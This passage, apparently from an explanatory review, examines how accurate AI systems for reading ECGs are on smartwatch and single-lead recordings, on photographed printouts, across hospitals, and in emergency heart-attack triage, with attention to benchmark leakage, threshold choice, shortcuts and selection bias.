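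Some tests simulated a device by deleting leads from stored hospital ECGs. Others used stored recordings from two real devices, an adhesive patch and a handheld recorder that approximates lead I. The table gives AUROCs, including the range across the seven rival models.

| Input | Seven rivals | RELAY |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.860–0.897 | 0.880 |
| Lead I alone (simulated) | 0.527–0.747 | 0.759 |
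| Handheld recorder (real) | 0.413–0.808 | 0.876 |
| Adhesive patch (real) | 0.481–0.704 | 0.815 |

The rows cover different diagnoses, so the higher scores on the handheld recorder don't mean that real devices are easier than simulated ones. The device recordings had labels only for rhythm and extra beats, whereas the first two rows average 24 sets of tasks, including structural disease and the risk of death.

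Missing information can't be the main reason for the drop on rhythm tasks, since a single lead shows when each beat occurs. With one randomly chosen lead, the rivals lost an average of 27.6 AUROC points out of 100 on the rhythm tasks and 27.1 on the others. If having fewer leads to read from were the main problem, the rhythm scores should have fallen much less than the others. Coppola and colleagues also cite a 2021 PhysioNet competition in which teams knew in advance that they would have to work with fewer leads, and scores changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two.

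Much of the loss seems to come from how the networks handle missing leads. Six of the seven comparison models require twelve leads, so the researchers filled the eleven missing ones with zeros, which gives the network the same input as a recording with eleven flat leads. The seventh, ST-MEM, accepts fewer leads but needs each one labelled. The patch's lead has no standard name, and ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.500 when the researchers labelled it as lead III to 0.820 when they labelled it as V4.

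RELAY avoids both problems. It cuts each recorded lead into short segments, links the segments into a network and leaves absent leads out. During its initial training on 9.2 million hospital ECGs, it received a random selection of one to twelve leads each time. In a controlled comparison on a separate dataset, filling absent leads with zeros throughout, instead of omitting them, lowered its AUROC by 5.6 to 6.4 points.

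RELAY ignores the order of its segments, each about 400 milliseconds long, which may be a drawback for reading rhythm. Shuffling the segments would leave its answer unchanged, so it can't follow the sequence of intervals between beats, and irregular intervals are one of the two main signs of atrial fibrillation. However, its developers report that adding the order lowered accuracy. With lead I alone, RELAY beat the best rival by only 1.2 points, which is a weak reason to switch models.

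More worryingly, thresholds set on twelve-lead ECGs did not work on handheld recordings. For each model, Coppola and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on twelve-lead ECGs, then applied it unchanged to the handheld recordings. Four of the other models flagged almost every recording, and the remaining three found at most 11% of the atrial fibrillation. RELAY found 98.7% of it, but its specificity fell to 41.4%, so it also flagged 59% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation. Its AUROC for the same task was 0.861, but AUROC does not show how a model performs at a particular threshold.

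Part of the problem is simple to fix. When the researchers instead chose the thresholds on lead I from hospital ECGs, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from about 50% (no better than chance) to 79.9% for ECG-JEPA, the strongest rival. RELAY reached only 73.7%. Developers have little excuse for skipping this step, since it needs no recordings from the new device.

### Watches on real wrists

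Some developers train their models to read a single lead from the start. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* describes how PulseAI, a Belfast company, trained an early network on twelve-lead recordings, using one randomly chosen lead at a time. This exposed the network to many wave shapes and heights.

PulseAI has since tested its software on watch recordings made for the purpose. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing*, a prospective study published in November 2025, recorded Apple Watch ECGs from 296 people at an Irish teaching hospital and compared Apple's algorithm with PulseAI's software on the same recordings. With inconclusive results counted as errors, Apple's algorithm had a sensitivity of 78.1% and a specificity of 81.0% for atrial fibrillation, compared with 98.4% and 96.1% for PulseAI's software. PulseAI's software also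 gave 92% fewer inconclusive results.

The difference was much smaller when people could try up to three times. Apple's algorithm then reached 92.2% and 91.0%, against 98.4% and 96.6% for the AI. For a patient willing to repeat the test, the gain in sensitivity is about 6 percentage points instead of 20. PulseAI was among the study's funders, and recordings made at a hospital may be cleaner than those people make at home.

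PulseAI (2026) announced on 5 November that the FDA had cleared its arrhythmia software for wearables through the 510(k) route. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) reported the clearance alongside the 92% figure. A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA considers a product equivalent to one already on sale, not that it has confirmed the 92% figure. The study also came out a year before the clearance, so the researchers may have tested a different version from the one the FDA cleared.

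Detecting weak pumping from a watch ECG is a harder test of transfer, because doctors don't normally diagnose it from any ECG. Pedroso and Khera (2025), in *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening*, describe a study in which more than 2,400 people enrolled remotely and sent in Apple Watch ECGs. The AI detected weak pumping with an AUROC of 0.88. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for the Prediction and Diagnosis of Cancer Therapy-Related Cardiac Dysfunction* adds that the watch ECG had to be taken within 30 days of an ultrasound scan.

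This is prospective evidence from real watches, and the AUROC is close to the 0.90 that the 2023 Yale noise study found with clean lead I signals from a hospital. The main weakness is that the result covers only people with a recent heart scan, which was needed as the reference standard. People whose doctors order heart scans are more likely to be ill than the average watch owner. In healthier people, the AUROC might be just as high, but the PPV would be lower.

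A later Yale model screens for structural heart disease more broadly. Its developers trained it on one lead from more than 266,000 hospital ECGs, then tested it on 30-second Apple Watch recordings from 600 new participants. HealthDay's *AI powered smartwatch can detect heart disease* reports that the model was 88% accurate at telling people with heart disease from those without. *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* (Brown, 2026) covers similar work that used a wearable-style ECG rather than one recorded on a wearable, and notes that real smartwatch recordings still need testing.

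### What a photograph loses

Many clinics keep ECGs only on paper or as scanned images. The paper normally moves at 25 millimetres a second and shows a millivolt as 10 millimetres of height, so the 0.1 millivolts of ST elevation that define a STEMI in most leads are only 1 millimetre high. Photographing the page with a phone held at an angle makes the far side look smaller. If that side shrinks by 10%, a wave there appears to have 10% less height and duration. A crease can bend the baseline by more than a millimetre, and glare can hide a wave completely.

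A photograph of a printed ECG lacks much of the original signal because the printout omits it. The usual American printout has four columns of three leads, each 2.5 seconds long, with one lead printed in full along the bottom, so most leads are missing three quarters of the recording. Leads in different columns also show different heartbeats, so a program can't compare them at the same instant to check for a misplaced electrode.

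One of the two ways to read such an image is to recover the voltages first, which is called digitisation. Software straightens the page, measures the grid to find the scale, identifies each lead, traces its line and converts the line to numbers that an ordinary AI-ECG system can read. A person can check the recovered trace for errors by laying it over the photograph. But any error carries through to the diagnosis, and a model designed for ten seconds of every lead gets only 2.5 seconds of most of them.

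The 2024 PhysioNet challenge had two tasks, recovering waveforms from images of paper ECGs and classifying the ECGs. It scored the waveforms by signal-to-noise ratio, which can be acceptable even when the ST segment is poorly recovered. For the artificial spike trace used in the earlier noise calculations, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 millivolts, half the ST elevation that defines a STEMI in most leads.

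The alternative is to train a network on the image itself. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* (Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2022) used software to draw images from 2.2 million stored Brazilian ECGs, with varied layouts and colours and rotations of up to 10 degrees. A network then learned from these images to recognise six rhythm and conduction disorders. It lost no accuracy in further tests on rotated, shifted and black-and-white images, but it had trained on similar variations. On 42 ECG images from the web, with unfamiliar layouts and artefacts, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.99 on drawn images.

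### ECG-GPT

The same group's newer model, ECG-GPT, turns an ECG image into a written report. Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, trained it on 2.9 million ECGs from Yale and validated it on 4.1 million from the United States, Brazil, Britain and Germany. Fewer than 2% of the validation ECGs were native images, which came from the hospitals themselves. Software drew the rest from stored signals, without the glare and creases of a real photograph.

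The model's sensitivity held up on native images for some findings and fell sharply for others:

| Finding | Yale, drawn | Mount Sinai, drawn | Mount Sinai, native | Houston, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 93.5% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| Left bundle branch block | 85.5% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Fast normal rhythm | 91.2% | 89.8% | 80.4% | 93.7% |
| Left anterior fascicular block | 80.8% | 77.6% | 45.3% | 69.8% |
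| Early beats from the atria | 61.6% | 47.9% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

A bundle branch block delays the impulse to one ventricle and widens every QRS complex, so it is easy to see even in a poor image. An early beat from the atria can be harder to see because it may occur once in ten seconds and differ from the beats around it only in its timing and a small P wave. The two Mount Sinai columns come from different sets of ECGs, so the type of image may not explain the whole difference between them.

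ECG-GPT writes text and gives no score, so each of its published AUROCs is the average of one sensitivity and one specificity. For atrial fibrillation in the Yale test, these were 86.2% and 98.3%, which gives the published 0.922. An AUROC from a model with a continuous score measures something different, so comparing the two would be unfair to ECG-GPT.

ECG-GPT performed poorly on heart attacks in the Yale test. It found 71% of the ECGs that cardiologists had reported as showing an acute heart attack, and only 26% of its heart-attack reports were correct. Only 0.7% of the ECGs showed a heart attack, so a program that never reported one would have been about 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.5% for ECG-GPT.

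On native images, the area under the precision–recall curve for heart attacks was 0.03 at Mount Sinai and 0.02 in Houston. For a yes-or-no output, this area is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the PPV, so at most about 6% of the heart-attack reports at Mount Sinai and 4% in Houston could have been right. The reference standard was a cardiologist's reading, not angiography.

Image size may be part of the problem. ECG-GPT works from images of 384 by 384 pixels. If a US letter page fills the image, one millimetre of paper, the ST elevation that defines a STEMI in most leads, takes up less than two pixels. Khunte and colleagues suggest that clinicians could upload phone pictures to get a first reading where no specialist is available, and call for prospective studies of how the tool works in practice. Using it this way seems reasonable to try for conduction disorders and common rhythms,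 but a clinic should not use it to decide whether someone with chest pain is having a heart attack.

General-purpose chatbots also accept photographs of ECGs. Their makers replace the underlying models every few months, so a published accuracy figure may describe a version no longer in use, and a study that doesn't name the exact version is of little use. Teaching ECGs on the web often appear beside their diagnosis, and a chatbot may have been trained on both. A fair test would therefore use unpublished photographs from ordinary care and, where the diagnosis allows, a reference standard that doesn't depend on the ECG.

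## Why do benchmark scores fall in new hospitals?

Researchers often benchmark AI-ECG systems on public datasets, but a system's accuracy usually drops on ECGs from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Sometimes the benchmark score was too high to begin with, and sometimes the new hospital has different patients, machines or labels, which researchers call dataset shift. Many published drops have both causes.

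### Four public datasets

| Dataset | Recordings | People | Where and when | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 48 half-hour recordings, two leads | 47 | Boston, 1975–1979 | Two or more cardiologists, beat by beat |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ten-second ECGs, twelve leads | 18,869 | Germany, 1989–1996 | Up to two cardiologists |
| CODE-15% | 345,779 ECGs of 7–10 seconds, twelve leads | 233,770 | Brazil, 2010–2016 | Cardiologists' reports, cross-checked against software |
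| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 800,035 ten-second ECGs, twelve leads | 161,352 | Boston, 2008–2019 | The ECG machines' software, or hospital records |

*MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes the oldest of these datasets, which consists of 48 portable recordings from patients of Beth Israel Hospital. The researchers picked 23 recordings at random and the other 25 because they showed less common but important rhythm disorders. Any result on this dataset therefore depends on 47 people and a deliberately unusual mix of recordings.

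Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) released a far larger collection in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. All of its ECGs came from one manufacturer's machines, according to *ECG-image-database*. People have validated the labels in only two of the dataset's ten parts, which researchers normally keep for tuning and testing.

*CODE-15%* covers 15% of the patients in a larger collection from a telehealth network in Minas Gerais, Brazil. It has only six labels, so it can't be used to test most diagnoses. MIMIC-IV-ECG comes from the successor of the hospital that supplied the MIT-BIH recordings. Its patients are much sicker than those in CODE-15%; *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) gives five-year death rates of 36% for MIMIC-IV-ECG and 4.7% for CODE-15%.

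### How a benchmark score becomes too high

A common mistake is to put heartbeats from one person in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage. One person's beats look alike, and each MIT-BIH recording contains about 2,300 beats. If a researcher shuffles all the beats and keeps a fifth for testing, a typical test beat will have about 1,800 beats from the same recording in the training set. The network can then score well on the test by recognising the shapes of that person's beats, which doesn't help it interpret a new patient's ECG.

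The standard remedy is to split the data by recording. Lunelli and colleagues train on 22 MIT-BIH recordings and test on another 22, leaving out four people with pacemakers. With this split, their network, xECG, labelled 97.6% of beats correctly, but its F1 was only 0.677. An earlier system had the same accuracy and an F1 of 0.529. The split still has a small leak, because recording 201 is in the training set and recording 202, which comes from the same patient according to *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database (Simple CSVs)*, is in the test set. The effect is probably small, since only one of the 22 test recordings is affected.

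Removing poor recordings also raises scores. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* kept 21,507 of 21,837 PTB-XL recordings after checks on signal quality and age, which is too few exclusions to matter much. If a network was 90% accurate on the remaining recordings and would have misread all 330 excluded ones, its accuracy on the full set would still be 88.6%. The effect can be larger in emergency care, where Lindow and colleagues excluded nearly 8% of patients because they had no usable ECG.

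Errors in the labels can raise or lower a score. If the labels come from an older program, a network trained on them learns the program's mistakes, and a test that uses the same program's labels counts those mistakes as correct. If the program misreads 5% of ECGs, a network that copied it perfectly would score 100% but be right only 95% of the time, while a network that read every ECG correctly would score 95%. The reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG come from the ECG machines' software, so a high score on labels taken from them partly measures agreement with that software.

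Having a cardiologist check the software's reading reduces this problem. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* (Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo et al., 2025) used labels checked this way from a New York health system. Some errors may remain, because a busy reader who sees the computer's answer first may accept it.

The case mix of a test set can make the task easier than it is in a hospital. The PTB-XL dataset has five broad categories: normal, heart attack, changes in the ST segment or T wave, conduction problems and thickened heart muscle. *ECG-SL* (2023) excluded all patients who fell into more than one category, which left 16,270 of 21,837 recordings. Lunelli and colleagues report that many other groups have simplified the dataset in the same way. Such tests don't measure whether a network can detect a heart attack in someone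 who also has a conduction problem, which can hide the signs of a heart attack.

Researchers can also inflate a result by choosing the threshold on the test data. Suppose a network gives random scores to 20 sick and 20 healthy people, and a researcher picks the threshold with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. That average will typically be about 59%, although the network's true performance is 50%. With 2,000 people in each group it would be about 51%, so the inflation mostly matters in small studies. Training many networks and reporting the one with the best test score has a similar effect.

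Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*. They did 670 training runs to find the best design for one of their networks, and used a separate validation set to choose the design and set its thresholds before testing it.

### How common are these problems?

Elhussain and colleagues reviewed 108 AI-ECG studies published up to May 2026 and assessed each with PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. It covers the participants, the model's inputs (predictors), the outcome and the analysis.

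| Area | Low or low-to-moderate risk of bias | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 34 |
| Predictors | 52 | 0 |
| Outcome | 86 | 0 |
| Analysis | 13 | 36 |
| Overall | 12 | 37 |

The remaining studies fell in between or were hard to classify. The usual faults in the analysis were a lack of external validation, signs that the model fitted its training data too closely, and unclear separation of training and test data. The zero for outcomes seems generous, because Elhussain and colleagues found that labelling methods varied between studies, and even a clearly defined label can be wrong.

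The review also found that benchmark studies of rhythm disorders often reported accuracy above 95%, sometimes close to 99%, while larger clinical studies had more moderate results. This pattern is consistent with benchmarks overstating how well AI-ECG systems perform, but it is weak evidence of how much. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, and Elhussain and colleagues described the results in words and ranges because the studies were too varied to pool.

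The review's search covered only PubMed and the Cochrane Library, so it probably missed many engineering papers, where benchmark results often appear. The last eight studies came from a targeted update for recent "high-impact" work, not a full new search. To measure how much accuracy falls, researchers need to test the same model at the hospital where it was developed and at other hospitals.

### Shortcuts

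A network may learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in its training data but has nothing to do with the heart. A commentary on the European Society of Cardiology's website describes a possible example in a system that Hasan and colleagues trained to sort images of printed ECGs into four classes: heart attack, past heart attack, abnormal heartbeat and normal. The system's accuracy was as high as 99.29%.

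According to the commentary, the images came from datasets that differed in filtering and in where the leads appeared on the page. The newer dataset used a 100 Hz low-pass filter, while the earlier ones used a 25 Hz filter, which makes the line visibly smoother. If most of the current heart attacks came from one source and most of the past ones from another, the network could tell them apart by the smoothness of the line or the layout of the page. This clue would disappear at a hospital that prints every ECG the same way.

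The commentary suggests this explanation only as a possibility, but it is worth taking seriously because several patients in both heart-attack groups had the STEMI pattern, which should have made the groups hard to separate. Training another network on only the margins and lead labels of the same images could test it. If that network could also sort the classes, the images must contain a shortcut.

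Stronger evidence comes from an experiment at Imperial College London. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 5.2 million unlabelled ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. The network turned each ECG into 256 numbers. Each training step used two ECGs from each of 512 patients, and moved the numbers for the same patient closer together and those for different patients further apart.

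This method rewards the network for recognising the ECG machine. If four hospitals each contribute a quarter of the patients, a network that can tell the hospitals apart can rule out three quarters of the wrong matches without learning anything about the heart. When Khattak and colleagues plotted the 256 numbers, most hospitals' ECGs formed separate clusters. The Brazilian ECGs formed two, one for each type of recording device.

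To measure the effect, the researchers trained a small classifier on labelled ECGs from Boston to predict sex and age from the 256 numbers, then tested it elsewhere. They compared the original network with a second version for which each training step used ECGs from only one hospital, so that recognising the machine gave no advantage.

| Test data | Sex, AUROC: mixed hospitals | Sex, AUROC: one hospital at a time | Age error in years: mixed hospitals | Age error in years: one hospital at a time |
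|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 0.939 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Brazil | 0.600 | 0.935 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Shanghai | 0.659 | 0.942 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 0.974 | 0.977 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| PTB-XL | 0.937 | 0.947 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The 24-year error in Brazil is worse than guessing the average age for every patient, which, judging from the spread of ages, would have given an error of about 15 years.

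Surprisingly, the large drops occurred in Brazil and Shanghai, whose ECGs were in the network's unlabelled training data. Performance did not drop much on UK Biobank or PTB-XL, which were not in that data. Adding more hospitals to the training data can therefore make a network worse at some of them if the training method favours separating ECGs by hospital.

Sex and age are useful labels for this experiment, even though doctors don't need an ECG to find them out. Hospitals rarely disagree about them, so different diagnostic habits can't explain the drop. The drop may be larger than in ordinary use because Khattak and colleagues froze the main network and trained only the small classifier, while developers often adjust the whole network for each task.

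UK Biobank participants are mostly healthy, and many are close to the age at which the network's errors are smallest, so the good results there also don't show that the network works better in Britain.

### The same model in other hospitals

Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues ran one of the largest external validations so far. They trained two networks, DeepECG-SL and DeepECG-SSL, on more than a million ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute to identify 77 findings. DeepECG-SL learned only from labelled ECGs, while DeepECG-SSL trained on unlabelled ones first. The team then tested both networks on 881,403 ECGs from eleven other datasets, seven from hospitals and four public.

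Overall performance barely changed outside Montreal. The AUROC of DeepECG-SL was 0.992 in Montreal, 0.983 at the other hospitals and 0.980 on the public datasets. DeepECG-SSL had almost the same results. Its unlabelled training data included 70% of MIMIC-IV-ECG, one of the public test datasets, but the researchers tested it only on the other patients in that dataset. DeepECG-SL did as well without training on the unlabelled data, so that training probably made little difference.

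These AUROCs are less impressive than they look because the researchers pooled all 77 findings before calculating them. Giving common findings higher scores than rare ones can also raise a network's pooled AUROC. Suppose one finding occurs in half of all ECGs and another in 1%. A program that ignored the ECG and always scored the first 0.5 and the second 0.01 would have an AUROC of only 0.5 for each finding, but a pooled AUROC of 0.82.

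Results for separate groups of findings are more informative. For heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart, the AUROC of DeepECG-SL fell from 0.984 in Montreal to 0.954 at the other hospitals and 0.867 on the public datasets. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since each source reported findings in its own way. For most of the other hospitals, a language model extracted the labels from the ECG reports. The extraction was very accurate, but any errors in the reports would carry over into the labels.

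DeepECG's results also depend on software that removes strong baseline wander and mains interference from the recordings and rescales their voltages to match Montreal's. Without this step, the pooled AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.813 in UK Biobank and from 0.995 to 0.828 in a Canadian study of ageing. A hospital that installed the network without the software could not expect the published accuracy. The software also detects interference by comparing each ECG with the average for its dataset, so a new hospital would probably need to collect some recordings before using the software.

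Networks that perform equally well where they were trained can perform very differently elsewhere. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained two DeepECG networks and two from other groups, ECGFounder and ECG-FM, to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. In Montreal, all four had an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.74. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the DeepECG networks reached 0.715 and 0.711, while the other two fell to 0.62 and 0.573.

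Lunelli and colleagues found something similar with BenchECG, a set of ten tasks that uses eight public datasets. In one task, networks learn to predict deaths from the Brazilian ECGs in CODE-15% and are then tested on the much sicker patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG. The score is the C-index, roughly the probability that the network gives a higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance.

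| Network | Brazil | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.827 | 0.706 |
| ECGFounder | 0.822 | 0.688 |
| xECG | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| SimDINOv2 Transformer | 0.785 | 0.701 |
| ST-MEM | 0.774 | 0.694 |
| xLSTM (no earlier training) | 0.650 | 0.630 |

ECGFounder ranked second in Brazil but last of the five pretrained networks in Boston. The xLSTM network's score fell the least, but only because it was low to begin with, so a small drop isn't evidence of a good model.

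The drops have several possible causes. The Brazilian scores are slightly too high because they come from the validation data that Lunelli and colleagues used to choose the best version of each network. Most of the networks had also trained on Brazilian ECGs before, but that can't be the main reason, because ECGFounder had not and its score fell the most. The Boston patients may also be harder to rank, since it is easier to tell a healthy person from a dying one than to say which of two very ill people will die first. The predictions were still of some use in Boston, where the quarter of patients with the highest xECG scores had about twice the risk of death of those in the middle half, after adjusting for age and sex.

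BenchECG also shows that networks now score almost the same on some benchmarks even when they differ widely on others. The AUROCs of the five pretrained networks ranged only from 0.923 to 0.930 on PTB-XL, but their F1 scores for labelling individual heartbeats on MIT-BIH ranged from 0.207 to 0.677. A developer who tested only on PTB-XL would not have seen how poorly some of them did on this task.

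Networks that detect a weakly pumping heart seem to transfer well to new hospitals. *Applying masked autoencoder-based self-supervised learning for high-capability vision transformers of electrocardiographies* reports external-validation AUROCs of 0.913 to 0.962 for networks trained at the University of Tokyo Hospital on 38,245 ECGs paired with ultrasound scans. An ultrasound measurement may be a more consistent label than a doctor's reading of an ECG. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that AUROCs depend partly on which patients a study includes, how it defines weak pumping and how much time passes between the ECG and the scan. It would therefore be unwise to rank networks from different studies by AUROC.

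### When the AUROC holds but sensitivity falls

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if a different ECG machine lowers everyone's score by the same amount. But the threshold doesn't change either, so the system flags fewer people.

Suppose a network's scores, before it converts them to a range of 0 to 1, follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2 for sick people and 0 for healthy people. With a threshold of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUROC is 0.92. If a new machine lowers every score by 1, the AUROC stays at 0.92 and specificity rises to 98%, but sensitivity falls to 50%, so the system misses half of the sick people instead of about one in six.

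Tarabanis and colleagues' results show a milder version of this in real patients. Their network uses an ECG with a normal rhythm, along with clinical data such as age and blood pressure, to detect people who have atrial fibrillation at other times. The team applied one threshold, 0.21, to all three patient groups.

| | New York (home) | Long Island | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
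| Sensitivity | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 84% | 88% | 73% |
| PPV | 54% | 48% | 66% |

On Long Island, the AUROC was slightly higher than where the network was developed, but sensitivity was 3 points lower. This was a fairly easy test, because the Long Island patients belonged to the same health system. In Greece, sensitivity rose, but the network also flagged 27% of people without atrial fibrillation, up from 16%. The Greek group had only 306 people, so the rise in sensitivity could be partly due to chance, but the rise in the false positive rate is probably too large for chance to explain.

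PPV was nonetheless highest in Greece, because atrial fibrillation was more common there. Judging from the other figures, about 38% of the Greek patients must have had it, compared with 20% in New York and 13% on Long Island. A hospital may need to set its own threshold, since the same threshold can give a different sensitivity and specificity at each site.

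## How accurate are these systems in routine and emergency care?

Most hospitals already have software that reads ECGs, so an AI-ECG system is worth installing only if it is more accurate than that software on the hospital's own patients. There is now quite a lot of evidence that AI can be more accurate at detecting heart attacks. But the best results come from patients whose ECGs had already worried a doctor or paramedic. When the same network is used on everyone who arrives with chest pain, it detects a much smaller share of the heart attacks.

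### What doctors change in automated readings

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated and final reports of 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. The automated reports came from GE's Marquette 12SL, a rule-based program. Physicians changed the wording of 31.3% of the reports. They removed "inferior infarct" (a heart attack, old or new, in the lower wall) from 32.0% of the reports that contained it, and "anterior infarct" (in the front wall) from 44.6%.

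If the physicians were always right, the program's PPV would be 68% for the first statement and 55% for the second. But Chiu and colleagues had no angiograms or ultrasound scans to check either the program or the physicians. The physicians also saw the program's reading before they wrote their own, so any mistake they accepted counts as a correct reading, which makes the program look more accurate than it is. A physician may also delete a phrase because it sounds too definite, without thinking it false, which makes the program look less accurate. Nobody can tell from the edits which effect is larger.

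Edits are an even weaker guide to what the program missed. When the automated report lacked a term related to heart attack or poor blood supply, physicians added it only 0.13% of the time. The program may rarely miss these problems, or busy physicians may rarely look for problems it hasn't reported. Edits about pacemakers are better evidence, because a patient's notes usually show whether they have one. The number of reports with pacemaker terms rose from 1,133 to 2,669 after review, so the program almost certainly missed many pacemakers.

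The rate of changes also depends on who is reading. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Eight physicians read half of the ECGs, so their habits have a large effect on the totals. The overall rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Newer versions of the program probably explain part of the drop, but the physicians also changed over those years.

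A smaller study, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, did compare automated readings with a separate careful analysis of the same ECGs. The software misread about 39% of ECGs from 526 patients, missing findings about as often as it reported false ones. An AI-ECG system could therefore improve on such software without being perfect.

### Patients who had already set off an alarm

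When doctors or paramedics suspect a blocked coronary artery, they can activate the catheterisation laboratory, which calls in a team at any hour so that cardiologists can perform angiography and reopen the artery. A false activation wastes the team's time and exposes the patient to an unnecessary procedure, but if they miss a blockage, heart muscle dies.

Queen of Hearts is Powerful Medical's network for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). Its best-known test included 1,032 patients for whom the catheterisation laboratory had been activated as an emergency in Boston, Sacramento or Houston between January 2020 and May 2024. Researchers later ran the network on each patient's first ECG. Angiography and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 patients. According to CRTonline (2025), a cardiology news site, the network flagged 553 of them (92%), while standard triage had recognised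 427 (71%) from the first ECG. The reported false-positive rates were 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for standard triage.

These false-positive rates don't fit the other published results. CRTonline gives them as 34 and 180 of the 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack. If the network had flagged only 34 of those patients, its specificity would be 92%, but the registry reported 81%, and *AI-Powered ECG Interpretation Found Better than Standard ECG in Acute MI* (Aggarwal, 2025) gives the same figure. A specificity of 81% means about 82 false positives, or 7.9% of all 1,032 patients. Similarly, the 431 false activations are 41.8% of 1,032. The two rates are therefore probably shares of everyone in the registry, and the counts of 34 and 180 probably come from mistakenly applying them to the 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack.

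On this reading, the network would have prevented about 349 of the 431 false activations (81%), which is still a large benefit. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, which covers 2,523 activations in another US registry, reports a similar figure. Its network gave a negative result for 79.7% of the patients who turned out not to have had a heart attack.

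Powerful Medical supported the Queen of Hearts registry, according to Aggarwal. Robert Herman, the company's chief medical officer and a shareholder, is first author on Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025). Co-authors Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers declared in the Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues that they held shares in the company.

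### How selection raises sensitivity

A bigger problem than the funding is that the registry includes only patients for whom someone had already activated the laboratory. It leaves out any patient with a blocked artery whom a doctor sent to an ordinary ward, so it can't be used to calculate what share of all blocked arteries either the doctors or the network would find.

The selection also makes the comparison of false alarms unfair to the doctors. All 431 patients without a heart attack were in the registry because of a human false alarm, so any other method was bound to look better on them. Tossing a coin would have prevented about half of the false activations, but it would also have missed about half of the heart attacks.

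The Swedish data show how much selection can matter. Lindow and colleagues' patients had simply come to an emergency department with chest pain, and Queen of Hearts found only 52% of the OMI cases among them. The study's published counts make it possible to separate the patients whose ECGs met the STEMI criteria from the rest:

| | Met STEMI criteria | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| OMI, flagged by the network | 100 of 107 (93%) | 143 of 360 (40%) |
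| No OMI, flagged by the network | 49 of 504 (10%) | 188 of 23,540 (0.8%) |

Sensitivity was 93% among patients with the classic pattern, almost the same as in the US registry, and 40% among those without it. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG* (2026), a study from Stony Brook University, also reports high sensitivity in patients who met the criteria, with 66 of 68 blocked arteries found. American doctors activate the laboratory for other reasons too, so the groups don't match exactly. Still, much of the gap between 92% and 52% could come from which patients were included, even if the network worked equally well in Sweden.

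Selection has the opposite effect on specificity. Patients without a blocked artery who trigger an activation usually have ECGs that resemble a heart attack, and the network is more likely to misclassify these than ordinary ECGs.

### Results in other groups of patients

*An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) tested Queen of Hearts on 304 activations at a Houston hospital. Powerful Medical ran Queen of Hearts without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Many of the patients are probably also in the US registry, because the hospital was one of the registry's three, the dates overlap, and two researchers worked on both studies. The study therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

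Of the 304 activations, 118 were false. The network would have prevented 86 of these but missed 20 of the 186 real cases, or about one for every four false activations prevented. That would be a poor trade if the network could cancel an activation by itself, because missing a blocked artery usually does much more harm than an unnecessary angiogram. Cooper and colleagues say that doctors should not use it as a stand-alone test. It did poorly after cardiac arrest, where it identified only 9 of 16 false activations, and worse when the ST changes had no clear explanation (5 of 14). They also warn that their data can't be used to compare the network's sensitivity with that of routine care, for the reason given above.

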